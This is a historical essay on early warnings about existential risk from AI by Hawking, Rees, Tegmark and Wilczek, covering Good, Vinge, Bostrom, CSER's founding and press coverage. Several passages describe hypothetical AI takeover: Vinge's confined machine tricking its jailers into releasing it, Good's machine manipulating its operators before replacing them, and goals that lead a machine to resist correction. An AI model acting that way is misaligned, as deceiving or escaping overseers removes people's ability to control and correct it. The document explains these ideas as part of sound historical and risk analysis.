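# Physicists and cosmologists who warned early about existential risk from AI: Hawking, Rees, Tegmark and Wilczek

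## The four scientists and the state of the debate before 2014

Between 2001 and 2018, a few prominent physicists and cosmologists warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end human civilisation. The best known were Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They gave their warnings in books, interviews, open letters and a May 2014 op-ed in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek signed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The idea behind the warnings was about half a century old by then, and had come more from statisticians, science-fiction writers and philosophers than from physicists.

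### The scientists

Hawking (1942–2018) worked on gravity and black holes at Cambridge and did no research on AI. He held the Lucasian Chair, once Isaac Newton's, from 1979 to 2009. In the 1960s he proved that, under very general conditions, an expanding universe must have a singularity in its past, and he later predicted that black holes give off heat radiation. His popular book *A Brief History of Time* (1988) sold more than ten million copies in twenty years, according to *Stephen William Hawking* (2020), the Royal Society's memoir of him by Carr, Ellis and colleagues.

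Rees, an astrophysicist, and Hawking were both supervised by Dennis Sciama as doctoral students in the 1960s. They later worked in the same building, where Rees often pushed Hawking's wheelchair into his office. Rees became Astronomer Royal, an honorary title, in 1995, and was president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010. His research concerns high-energy astrophysics and the formation of cosmic structure, according to *Lord Martin Rees*, a profile on the site of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). He too had done no technical work on AI. He came to the subject through a general interest in catastrophes, and in 2012 he helped set up a Cambridge centre to study them. He did not sign the 2014 op-ed.

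Tegmark was a cosmologist and physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the author of a popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. In 2014 he had not yet begun his machine-learning research. Wilczek, also at MIT, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. He had no record as an AI researcher.

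Russell, by contrast, was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which a large share of the field's students learned it. The op-ed therefore had a specialist among its signatories, though newspapers tended to attribute it to Hawking. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of the advisory board of the centre that Rees had helped to found, so the signatories had not come together by chance.

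Rees was also one of the two editors of the memoir of Hawking, in which Carr and colleagues wrote that Hawking's comments "attracted exaggerated attention even on topics where he had no special expertise". Their examples included the dangers from intelligent machines. The sentence contains two complaints. The first is about Hawking's expertise, and it leads to the question of whether the warnings were well founded. That depends on arguments and evidence about machines, not on Hawking's reputation. The second is about attention, and it leads to the question of whether the fame of these men helped or hurt the warnings' chances of a fair hearing. Only evidence about newspapers, the public and governments can settle that, since a celebrity's support can discredit a sound warning or spread a weak one. The common reply that these men were not AI experts bears on both questions, and people who make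 it do not always notice which one they are answering.

### The terms of the argument

The standard definition of *existential risk* comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). An existential risk is both global and beyond recovery. It threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would count, as would a disaster that left some people alive with no prospect of ever rebuilding. Thinning of the ozone layer does not count because humanity can endure it, even though it is global, and genocide does not count because it is local, even though it destroys its victims. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not count either.

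Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the first detonation as an existential risk, because he thinks decisions should depend on the probability that people can reasonably assign with the knowledge they have. On this view, a warning about AI can be justified even if the danger later turns out to have been nil. Critics can object, however, that a probability based on judgement is easy to inflate.

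*Human-level AI*, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Such a machine could answer quiz questions, do a company's accounts and then learn to draft a contract. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but its skill at quiz questions did not make it a human-level AI. A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. It would outdo the best chess players, chemists, generals and novelists, each at their own work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can only play chess.

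An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which machines design increasingly capable successors. It would begin when engineers built a machine slightly better than themselves at designing such machines. That machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and each step might take less time than the last. If so, people would have little time to correct a mistake.

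The *control problem* is the problem of ensuring that a machine more capable than people continues to act as they intend. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, a superintelligence's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked, though without malice. The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and argued that a powerful machine pursuing some other goal might use up the scarce resources people need to survive.

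### From Good to Bostrom

Fears of this kind go back to the Victorians. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser published on the web forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who expected machines to succeed humanity and called for them all to be destroyed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that people should therefore expect them "to take control" at some stage.

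Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the mechanism more clearly than Butler or Turing had. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes cited as 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine could design better machines, that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

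Good wanted the machine built, though later writers took this passage as a warning. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He expressed his worry in a subordinate clause, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People sometimes leave that clause out when they repeat the passage, as organism.earth does on its quotation page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

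Good was less optimistic elsewhere. In 1959, as lukeprog notes, he had written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he considered the obvious remedy of switching off the power and explained why it might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. He also proposed an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

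Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience and attached the word "singularity" to it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because enthusiasts had already spent three decades promising AI within thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

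Vinge's more durable contribution was his argument that confining a superhuman machine would not work. He compared the machine to a prisoner locked in a house, whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. In the year he spends planning, they do about half a minute's worth of thinking. Sooner or later, Vinge argued, the prisoner would give them helpful advice that also set him free. Building strict rules into the machine would not solve the problem, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition between companies and states would favour machines without them. This economic claim about competition is much easier to believe than Vinge's predicted dates.

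Bostrom then turned a loose set of worries into an academic subject. His 2002 paper lists ways in which humanity might go extinct, ordered roughly by probability, though he meant the order only as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody turns off. He later argued in the journal *Global Policy* that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. By this argument, research on a disaster can be worthwhile even if the disaster is unlikely.

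Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014. Its central comparison, according to the Oxford Martin School's publication notice (2014), is between people and other animals. What becomes of many species is now largely up to people, and what becomes of people could one day be up to a machine. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, sets out the two claims on which the case for danger rests. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, aim only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to one's goals. Together, the two claims imply that intelligence does not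 make a machine safe, and that even a machine with a harmless-sounding aim may have reason to resist correction. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, gave the grim example of a machine that keeps people "safe and happy" by sealing them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

How fast such a machine might arrive is a separate matter, and here Bostrom offered a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it (he calls this optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance):

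dI/dt = O / R

At first the effort, O, comes mostly from human engineers, but past a "crossover point" it comes mostly from the system. Suppose that O is then proportional to the system's intelligence, I. If the difficulty, R, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If R rises in proportion to I, the system improves at a steady pace, with no explosion. If R rises faster than that, progress slows down. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how R behaves, which nobody had measured in 2014.

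Critics focused on this part of the book. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which would mean that R climbs steeply. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly speeds up its progress, so she doubted the link between effort and results. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it, and he could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world. Brundage, who admired the book, conceded that it hardly settled the issue. These objections weaken the case for a sudden takeover by one machine, but they are much weaker against the control problem, which would remain if progress were slow, though there would be more time to work on it.

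### AI in 2012 to 2014

The machines of the time were far from any of this. In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won, by a wide margin, the annual ImageNet contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights, and the result persuaded many researchers to take up the method. The public knew about Watson's quiz victory, experimental self-driving cars, and phone voice assistants, which could set an alarm but could not follow a conversation for long.

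In the op-ed, Hawking and his co-authors cited self-driving cars, a computer's win at *Jeopardy!* and the assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana as recent landmarks. They left out ImageNet, which in hindsight was the most important result of the period. Newspaper readers knew their examples, but the examples were also easy to mock because Siri did not look like a threat to civilisation. The op-ed said that such achievements would probably pale beside those of the coming decades, and its argument depended only on that prediction. According to Bostrom's summary of expert opinion, human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but could come much earlier or much later.

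Very few academics worked on the control problem. The op-ed described little serious research outside four non-profit institutes: Rees's Cambridge centre, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found. The signatories had ties to two of the four and an interest in seeing them grow, but Brundage gave a similar account of the literature. He wrote that before Bostrom's book, the topic had been mostly confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books.

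Newspapers had hardly covered existential risk from AI before 2014. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the British press for articles that mentioned both AI and existential risk, and the earliest she found dated from 2007. She credits the founding of the Cambridge centre in 2012 with bringing the phrase "existential risk" to the media's attention. Some tabloids called the centre "the centre for Terminator studies". The op-ed came out on 1 May 2014, about two months before *Superintelligence*, the fullest scholarly version of the argument, so many newspaper readers first met it under Stephen Hawking's name.

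## Martin Rees: from Our Final Century to the Cambridge centre on existential risk

Rees published *Our Final Century* in Britain in 2003, eleven years before the op-ed, and his American publisher released it as *Our Final Hour*. The book surveys the ways people might bring disaster on themselves in the twenty-first century, and AI is a small part of it. In 2012 Rees helped found a research centre at Cambridge, which many newspapers assumed was mainly about robots.

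### The fifty-fifty odds

Near the end of the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reprints, Rees put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive to the end of the century. Reviewers seized on this sentence. Rees was talking about civilisation, which is easier to destroy than the species. If a plague brought down governments and cities, and the survivors rebuilt them over several centuries, present civilisation would not have survived. By Bostrom's definition, though, the plague would not have been an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have recovered.

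Publishers and journalists soon dropped the distinction. Tickell's review copy was subtitled "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival" (*A darker future for our pale blue dot*, 2003), and the blurb on the bookseller QBD's page, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gives "our species" the same chance. *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) still repeated the figure. The Greek news site Proto Thema presented the outcome as certain, with a headline that translates as "Humanity will not make it to the end of the century". Rees himself was milder, writing in the New Statesman (2014) that he had not thought people would wipe themselves out, only that they would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

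He had introduced the figure with the words "I think", and no calculation leads up to it in the prologue. His starting point was the Cold War. Many experts, among them some who had controlled nuclear policy, believed that the world had been lucky to get through it, and some put the cumulative risk of all-out war at as much as 50 per cent. Rees added that a threat which looks modest in any one year mounts up over decades. If the risk of collapse is p each year, the chance S of getting through n years is

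S = (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.7 per cent and n is 97, the number of years from 2003 to 2100, S is about one half. The gloomiest Cold War estimate, spread over 45 years, is about 1.5 per cent a year. Rees's odds therefore follow if an average year of this century is about half as dangerous as the pessimists believed the nuclear stand-off had been. That is a large claim, but less extreme than "fifty-fifty" sounds. However, nobody could measure p, and S depends heavily on it. At 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation's chance of surviving to 2100 is about 91 per cent.

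Rees expected the risk to rise because destructive power was passing from governments to individuals. Only a handful of people could have started a nuclear war. Biotechnology and computer networks, he argued, would let a lone fanatic do enormous harm, and every country has a few people with the mentality of those who write computer viruses. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent. Even a well-run laboratory can also let a pathogen escape by accident. Rees doubted that the world would ever reach the point where millions of people each had a doomsday weapon, which he compared to a house of cards too tall to build. He thought lesser disasters would come first, and might be frequent enough to make society decay. He bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a biological attack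 or accident would cause a million casualties in a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Whether he won depends on the disputed origin of covid-19.

### The place of AI in the book

The prologue's first list of dangers includes engineered airborne viruses, techniques for changing human character, tiny machines that copy themselves out of control and, last, superintelligent computers. Rees wrote that such computers "may even one day" threaten people, and he described some of the new threats as still conjectural. The first chapter, "Technology Shock", opens with a version of Good's "last invention" remark and a line about science altering human beings themselves.

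None of the chapter titles in *Our Final Hour* (Rees, 2003) mentions AI. The chapter "Technology Shock" takes up 16 of the book's 228 pages, and the other titles refer to terror and error, natural hazards, human damage to the Earth, slowing science down and life beyond Earth. The American publisher, Hachette Book Group, mentions viruses, nanomachines and particle collisions in its advertising for the book, but not computers. The Cambridge centre's summary of *Our Final Century* (Rees, 2004) doesn't mention computers either. The book does contain an early warning about AI, but a reader in 2003 would have come away worried about germs.

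Rees worried less about physics experiments than about germs, but they gave him a clear example of an ethical problem. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, began smashing atomic nuclei together, some physicists had asked whether the collisions might set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth, or even tear space. Everyone agreed that this was extremely unlikely. Rees asked who had the right to accept even a tiny chance of it on behalf of everyone else. The same question applies to a company that builds an AI it may be unable to control, but AI experts do not agree that the chance of catastrophe is tiny.

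### What the reviewers objected to

Tickell, a former diplomat, thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers. He expected people to greet the book with the scepticism that past prophecies of doom had earned, and said he had greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognised a problem. The failure of past prophecies proves little about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. It is better evidence about lesser collapses, which leave witnesses, but Tickell himself wrote that only ours remains of the thirty or so urban societies that have arisen since the last ice age.

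The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called Rees's odds "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork", and observed that most of the dangers combine a very small probability with an enormous loss. The criticism is fair, and Rees later conceded the general point in CSER's *How soon will robots take over the world?*, where he called scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science-fiction writers. Given that view, he can still defend his odds as a rough expression of ignorance, but he cannot expect anyone to base plans on them.

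Robert Park (2003), in *End of the world?*, made a more useful criticism because he addressed a mechanism. One danger in Rees's book is "grey goo", self-copying nanomachines that turn everything they touch into more of themselves. Rees thought this a remote possibility but invoked Pascal's wager, arguing that even a tiny chance may deserve attention when multiplied by the number of possible deaths. Park replied that the chance was zero. Bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, but they have not consumed the Earth because they run out of food, and nanomachines would face the same limit. If Park is right, the size of the disaster doesn't matter, because multiplying it by zero gives zero. Dismissing the danger from AI in the same way would require an equally specific reason why a machine could not escape its makers' control, which the general complaint that Rees was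 an alarmist does not provide.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book's tone was alarmist. The philosopher Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, found "no element of scaremongering" in it. Rees defended himself partly by saying that he had not chosen the titles. He had written *Our Final Century?* with a question mark, which his British publisher deleted. His American publisher then changed "Century" to "Hour" because, he joked, Americans like instant gratification. Asked in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. He added that he was not an expert in many of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were. His defence works for the titles and the headlines, but he made the fifty-fifty estimate himself.

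### The argument from deep time

Rees admitted that cosmology might seem an odd starting point for a book about earthly dangers, but he argued in an essay for Times Higher Education that a cosmic perspective makes those dangers more concerning. Most educated people know that life has been evolving for billions of years, but many think of humanity as the end of the process. Cosmologists know that the Sun has about six billion years left, longer than the Earth has existed, and that life could in principle spread to other planets and outlive the Sun. What people do in this century might therefore decide whether that future contains complex life or, in Rees's phrase, "nothing but base matter". Rees compared the present to the Silurian period, more than 300 million years ago, when the first creatures crawled on to land. If something had killed off those unimpressive animals, much of later life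 might never have appeared.

This is an argument about stakes. It can be written as a product:

expected loss = P(collapse) × P(no recovery, given collapse) × value of the lost future

Astronomy bears on the last term because it shows how long the future could be, and anyone who thinks future lives matter will conclude that the term is very large. The first two terms depend on viruses, governments, computers and survivors' ability to start again, none of which the age of the Sun affects. The six billion years would lie ahead whether the chance of disaster this century were one in two or one in a billion.

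The length of the future is therefore no reason to rank one danger of extinction above another. An engineered plague and a runaway machine that each killed everyone would destroy the same future. Which deserves more effort depends on how likely each is and how much difference the effort would make. Nor can Rees's fifty-fifty odds simply be multiplied by the billions of years that extinction would take away, because they are the odds of a setback, and he thought extinction much less likely. Readers may easily confuse the two, since the odds and the phrase "near eternity" appear within a few lines of each other in the prologue.

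Geologists can count craters to estimate how often large asteroids strike, which is why Rees could tell the Sunday Times, in an interview that CSER summarises, that he was not much concerned about them. No such record exists for engineered viruses or intelligent machines. The "doomsday argument", associated with the cosmologist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, is an attempt to estimate the risk of extinction without one. According to this argument, people alive today would be improbably early members of the human race if trillions more were still to come, so they should raise their estimate of the chance of early extinction. This reasoning is disputed, and even if it is sound, it does not indicate what the cause would be.

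A large future is also a reason to avoid excessive caution, as Park's review illustrates. Stopping a line of research may prevent one disaster but may also leave people without the tools to survive another. Park's example was an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the twenty-second century, which astronomers could now find and engineers might deflect. The same future is at risk in both cases, so its size cannot determine whether research should go faster or slower.

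### The founding of the Cambridge centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a taxi ride that the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to found Skype, in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled being struck that someone from the software business took the idea so seriously. Price was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College. He saw himself as a "catalyst" who could bring the two men and their circles together, and he soon took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity.

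The concern with AI came from Tallinn and Price. Price noted that biotechnology got the most attention in Rees's work. His own case for worrying about machines rested on three claims: human intelligence is an accident of biology, limited by such things as the width of the birth canal; people dominate other species because of their intelligence; and technology is likely to get round the biological limits. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, he used gorillas to make the comparison with animals that Bostrom would later make in *Superintelligence*. Price did not claim to be an expert, and he had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi. But he saw no good reason for confidence either, and he thought that this was enough to justify research. He returned to this position on the burden of proof in a 2024 paper.

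Tallinn was worried about existential risk and also helped fund the centre. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the founders announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding, and a donation from Tallinn paid for the first lectures, workshops and grant applications. Rees joined Price, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta in applying to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. Hawking and other well-known academics became advisers.

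Rees's contribution is harder to measure, because nobody can now separate his influence from that of Cambridge's name. Price believed that the subject suffered from its association with science fiction, and that serious people's reluctance to study it was itself a danger. He wanted Cambridge to give it "academic respectability". In a statement reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, the founders say openly that they want to use the university's reputation for this purpose. As a former president of the Royal Society, Rees made it difficult to dismiss the project as a hobby for programmers. He also brought it an audience. *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (University of Auckland, 2014) says that its writer first heard of the centre in Rees's TED talk.

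The headlines treated the centre less seriously. The University of Cambridge announced the plan on 25 November 2012, and the next day the Independent ran Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012) with a photograph of a Toyota robot playing the violin. The BBC illustrated *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* with a picture of the Terminator, although its report also listed biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change as the centre's subjects and quoted Price's much more sober description of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "Terminator style". Hill, a Canadian columnist who worked from the BBC story in *Robot uprising to be studied*, found three of the four dangers perfectly reasonable but wondered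 whether the other was "batshit crazy". The headlines focused on AI, which was the part of the programme that was easiest to laugh at and that Rees himself stressed least.

### Pathogens, networks and AI

Rees continued to put biological threats first. The centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the journalist Richard Sergay that Rees was particularly worried about new biological weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the AI of the day was not capable enough to cause a global catastrophe, though that might change within decades. Much later, on the podcast Keen On America, Rees again named engineered pathogens and the collapse of networks as the most dangerous technological threats of the near future. The host, who had just interviewed the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, remarked on how much more Hinton feared AI. Rees explained his ranking by saying that nuclear weapons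 require large plants, which inspectors can find, whereas a small laboratory that nobody is watching may be enough to make a dangerous pathogen.

That is a good reason to fear pathogens but a weaker reason to fear AI less, because the two dangers overlap. As Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay, AI is a general-purpose technology that speeds up work in other fields, including weapons research. AI that made viruses easier to design would increase the danger Rees ranks highest.

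Rees's 2018 book *On the Future* returned to the themes of *Our Final Century* in a calmer tone. In an interview reported by Salon (2018), he called himself an optimist about what technology could do for people but "an ethical pessimist" about whether they would use it well. He told the Sunday Times to expect "a bumpy ride through this century", in which humanity would be lucky to avoid some catastrophic setbacks. He blamed politics for part of the danger, complaining in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* that the great problems need global action and long-term planning, while governments focus on the short term. Rees (2019) gave another reason for inaction in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*. Medieval people expected their grandchildren to live much as they did, but modern governments are not confident enough in any picture of the future to commit to it.

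In the near term, Rees worried mostly about ordinary kinds of failure from AI. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, an essay for Prospect, he feared that automation would enrich an elite, and discussed redistribution and better-paid public jobs for carers and gardeners. In *Visions of the technological future*, Rees (2020) thought that AI and biotechnology might help with the crises of a crowded world, but could also "radically destabilise societies". But in *Martin Rees*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also named Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, as one of his heroes, and hoped that machines would work through the ten-dimensional geometry of string theory, which may be too hard for human brains.

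Rees gave a fuller statement in an interview with the Greek newspaper Kathimerini that was online by July 2026 (Andriotakis, *Martin Rees*). He said the greatest immediate danger was excessive dependence on global networks controlled by AI. Satellite navigation, air traffic control and supply chains span the world, so a fault or an act of sabotage in one place could spread through the whole system. He dismissed the "singularity", the sudden transformation that Vinge had forecast and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised, as pure science fiction. He expected computers to become more powerful but saw no reason to assume that they would act on the real world in the way Kurzweil imagined.

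The two answers are hard to reconcile. If AI runs supply chains and air traffic, it already acts on the real world without a robot body. Rees had in mind a system that breaks down or is attacked, whereas the control problem concerns a system that pursues the wrong goal very effectively. The networks he described would give such a system many ways to pursue that goal. His doubt about the singularity is better founded as a doubt about how fast it would happen, which several critics of Bostrom shared.

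### Electronic successors

Rees looked further ahead than most people who worry about AI. In an essay quoted in Afflictor's *It Won't Be The Minds Of Humans, But Those Of Machines*, he wrote that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, and that humans may already be close to those limits. Silicon, he argued, is not limited in this way. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that experts largely agreed machines would overtake people but disagreed about how fast. He counted himself among the cautious, who expected it to take centuries rather than decades. But even a few centuries are brief compared with the billions of years ahead, so he suggested that human thought might turn out to be "a transient and primitive precursor" of what machines would do.

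In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees (2017) suggested that the change might begin on Mars. Governments on Earth would probably restrict genetic modification and the merging of people with machines. Settlers on Mars would be beyond the reach of regulators and badly adapted to the planet, so they would have a strong incentive to redesign themselves. In Scientific American, he applied the same reasoning to the search for alien life, proposing that if human intelligence is only a brief phase before machines take over, most aliens may be machines too.

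This is consistent with his scorn for the singularity, since he expected a slow succession. Rees told Kathimerini that electronic robots may well replace people in the end, and that whether to welcome this depends on whether the robots are conscious. Most writers on the control problem instead assume that humanity loses its future if machines replace it. Rees thought the robots' dominance would be welcome if they could appreciate the beauty of the universe better than people do, but very sad if they could not. His argument from deep time implies that the loss would then be enormous, because the billions of years ahead would contain intelligence but nobody to enjoy the universe. He suspected that consciousness might require a biological body, but said his mind was still open.

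## Stephen Hawking's warnings, 2001 to 2018

Hawking was warning about intelligent machines by September 2001, two years before Rees published *Our Final Century*. He returned to the subject in interviews and speeches until a few months before his death in March 2018, and a posthumous book published that October included a chapter on it. He reused many of the same sentences over those seventeen years, but his advice changed considerably.

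### The Focus interview of 2001

The German magazine Focus printed an interview with Hawking alongside an introduction to his forthcoming book *The Universe in a Nutshell*, IT World Canada reported. The magazine asked whether intelligent robots or a genetically engineered "super race" was more likely to succeed humanity. Hawking replied that genetic engineering could improve people, but slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He proposed connecting brains directly to computers so that the machines would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

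The interview went from English into German and back again, and the remedy came out wrong. Paton Walsh (2001), in *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, told readers of the Observer that Hawking wanted people to modify their genes to keep ahead of machines. He also had Hawking saying that computers double their performance "every month". A quantity that doubles every d years grows over t years by a factor of

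2^(t/d)

If computer performance doubles every 18 months, it improves about 4,000-fold in the 18 years that one round of genetic engineering takes. Doubling every month would raise that factor to about 10^65.

Two weeks later KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, obtained the original English from Hawking and published a correction, *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). Because of the mistranslation, Kurzweil had objected that breeding cleverer people would be absurdly slow, which was Hawking's own point. Hawking's wording is not in doubt, because Highfield (2001) printed nearly the same answer in the Daily Telegraph that October, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*.

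Hawking repeated the comparison between genes and computers almost word for word in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* in December 2014. He had a practical reason to repeat himself, since he spelled out his words with a computer controlled by a single lever, and Rees recalled that even one sentence took him several minutes. As a result, his remarks became "aphoristic or oracular", a style that suited newspapers.

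### The BBC interview of December 2014

On 2 December 2014 Hawking was in London to demonstrate a new communication system. Intel had designed it, and the British company SwiftKey had contributed software that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. He gave an interview to Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent. According to the BBC page *Stephen Hawking*, which introduces the full recording, the topics included the new system and the threat from AI.

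Hawking brought up extinction himself, in answer to a more modest question from Cellan-Jones about the state of the technology. Accounts of the question differ. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* describes it as being about the new system, which used a basic form of AI, while an AI researcher's reply, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, describes it as being about how far engineers had come towards creating AI.

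In the answer that news agencies printed, Hawking said that the primitive forms of AI people already had were very useful. But he thought that developing "full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete, and the machines would supersede them.

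The second sentence became the headline. The BBC quoted it near the top of its report without the words "But I think", and put the praise further down. The headline also omitted "full", the word that distinguished a hypothetical machine from the software on Hawking's wheelchair. Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* kept the praise but compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films and called him the "world's most brilliant living scientist".

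Hawking's own words were alarming, however. He said AI "could" end the human race, but he used "would" each time he described how it would happen. He left it unclear whether "superseded" meant that machines would kill people or that people would stop being in charge. Either might be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but most readers probably pictured machines killing people.

The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the conversation program Cleverbot. He expected full AI within the next few decades but thought people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". Cellan-Jones then consulted Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, for a BBC follow-up, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* Medlock thought everyone in AI should welcome Hawking's intervention, because they had a duty to consider the bad consequences of their work as well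 as the good. But he advised taking any claim that full AI was imminent "with a big pinch of salt". Hawking had not made that claim to the BBC and had given no date for full AI.

### AFP's round of experts

Four days after the interview, the news agency AFP published *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), which found experts divided in their reactions. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne University, was pleased that "a scientist from the 'hard sciences'" had spoken out, since she had been saying the same thing for years. She expected people to gradually hand over responsibility for human life to machines, a slightly different worry because it could happen without any machine redesigning itself. Bostrom saw no immediate threat, but he thought machines would eventually surpass biological intelligence and that the transition would carry existential risks.

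The four who worked in computing were less impressed. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and moral philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no data to show that technology would develop separately from humans. Mathieu Lafourcade, who worked on AI and language at Montpellier, found it "a little apocalyptic". He pointed out that chess programs already beat people without being more intelligent than them. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime, because robots lacked the common sense to cope with noise, mess and people.

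Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, admired Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots BigDog and WildCat but noted that a human still directed them. He thought motivation was the greatest obstacle. People evolved an urge to survive, and he expected engineers to find it very difficult to build one into a machine.

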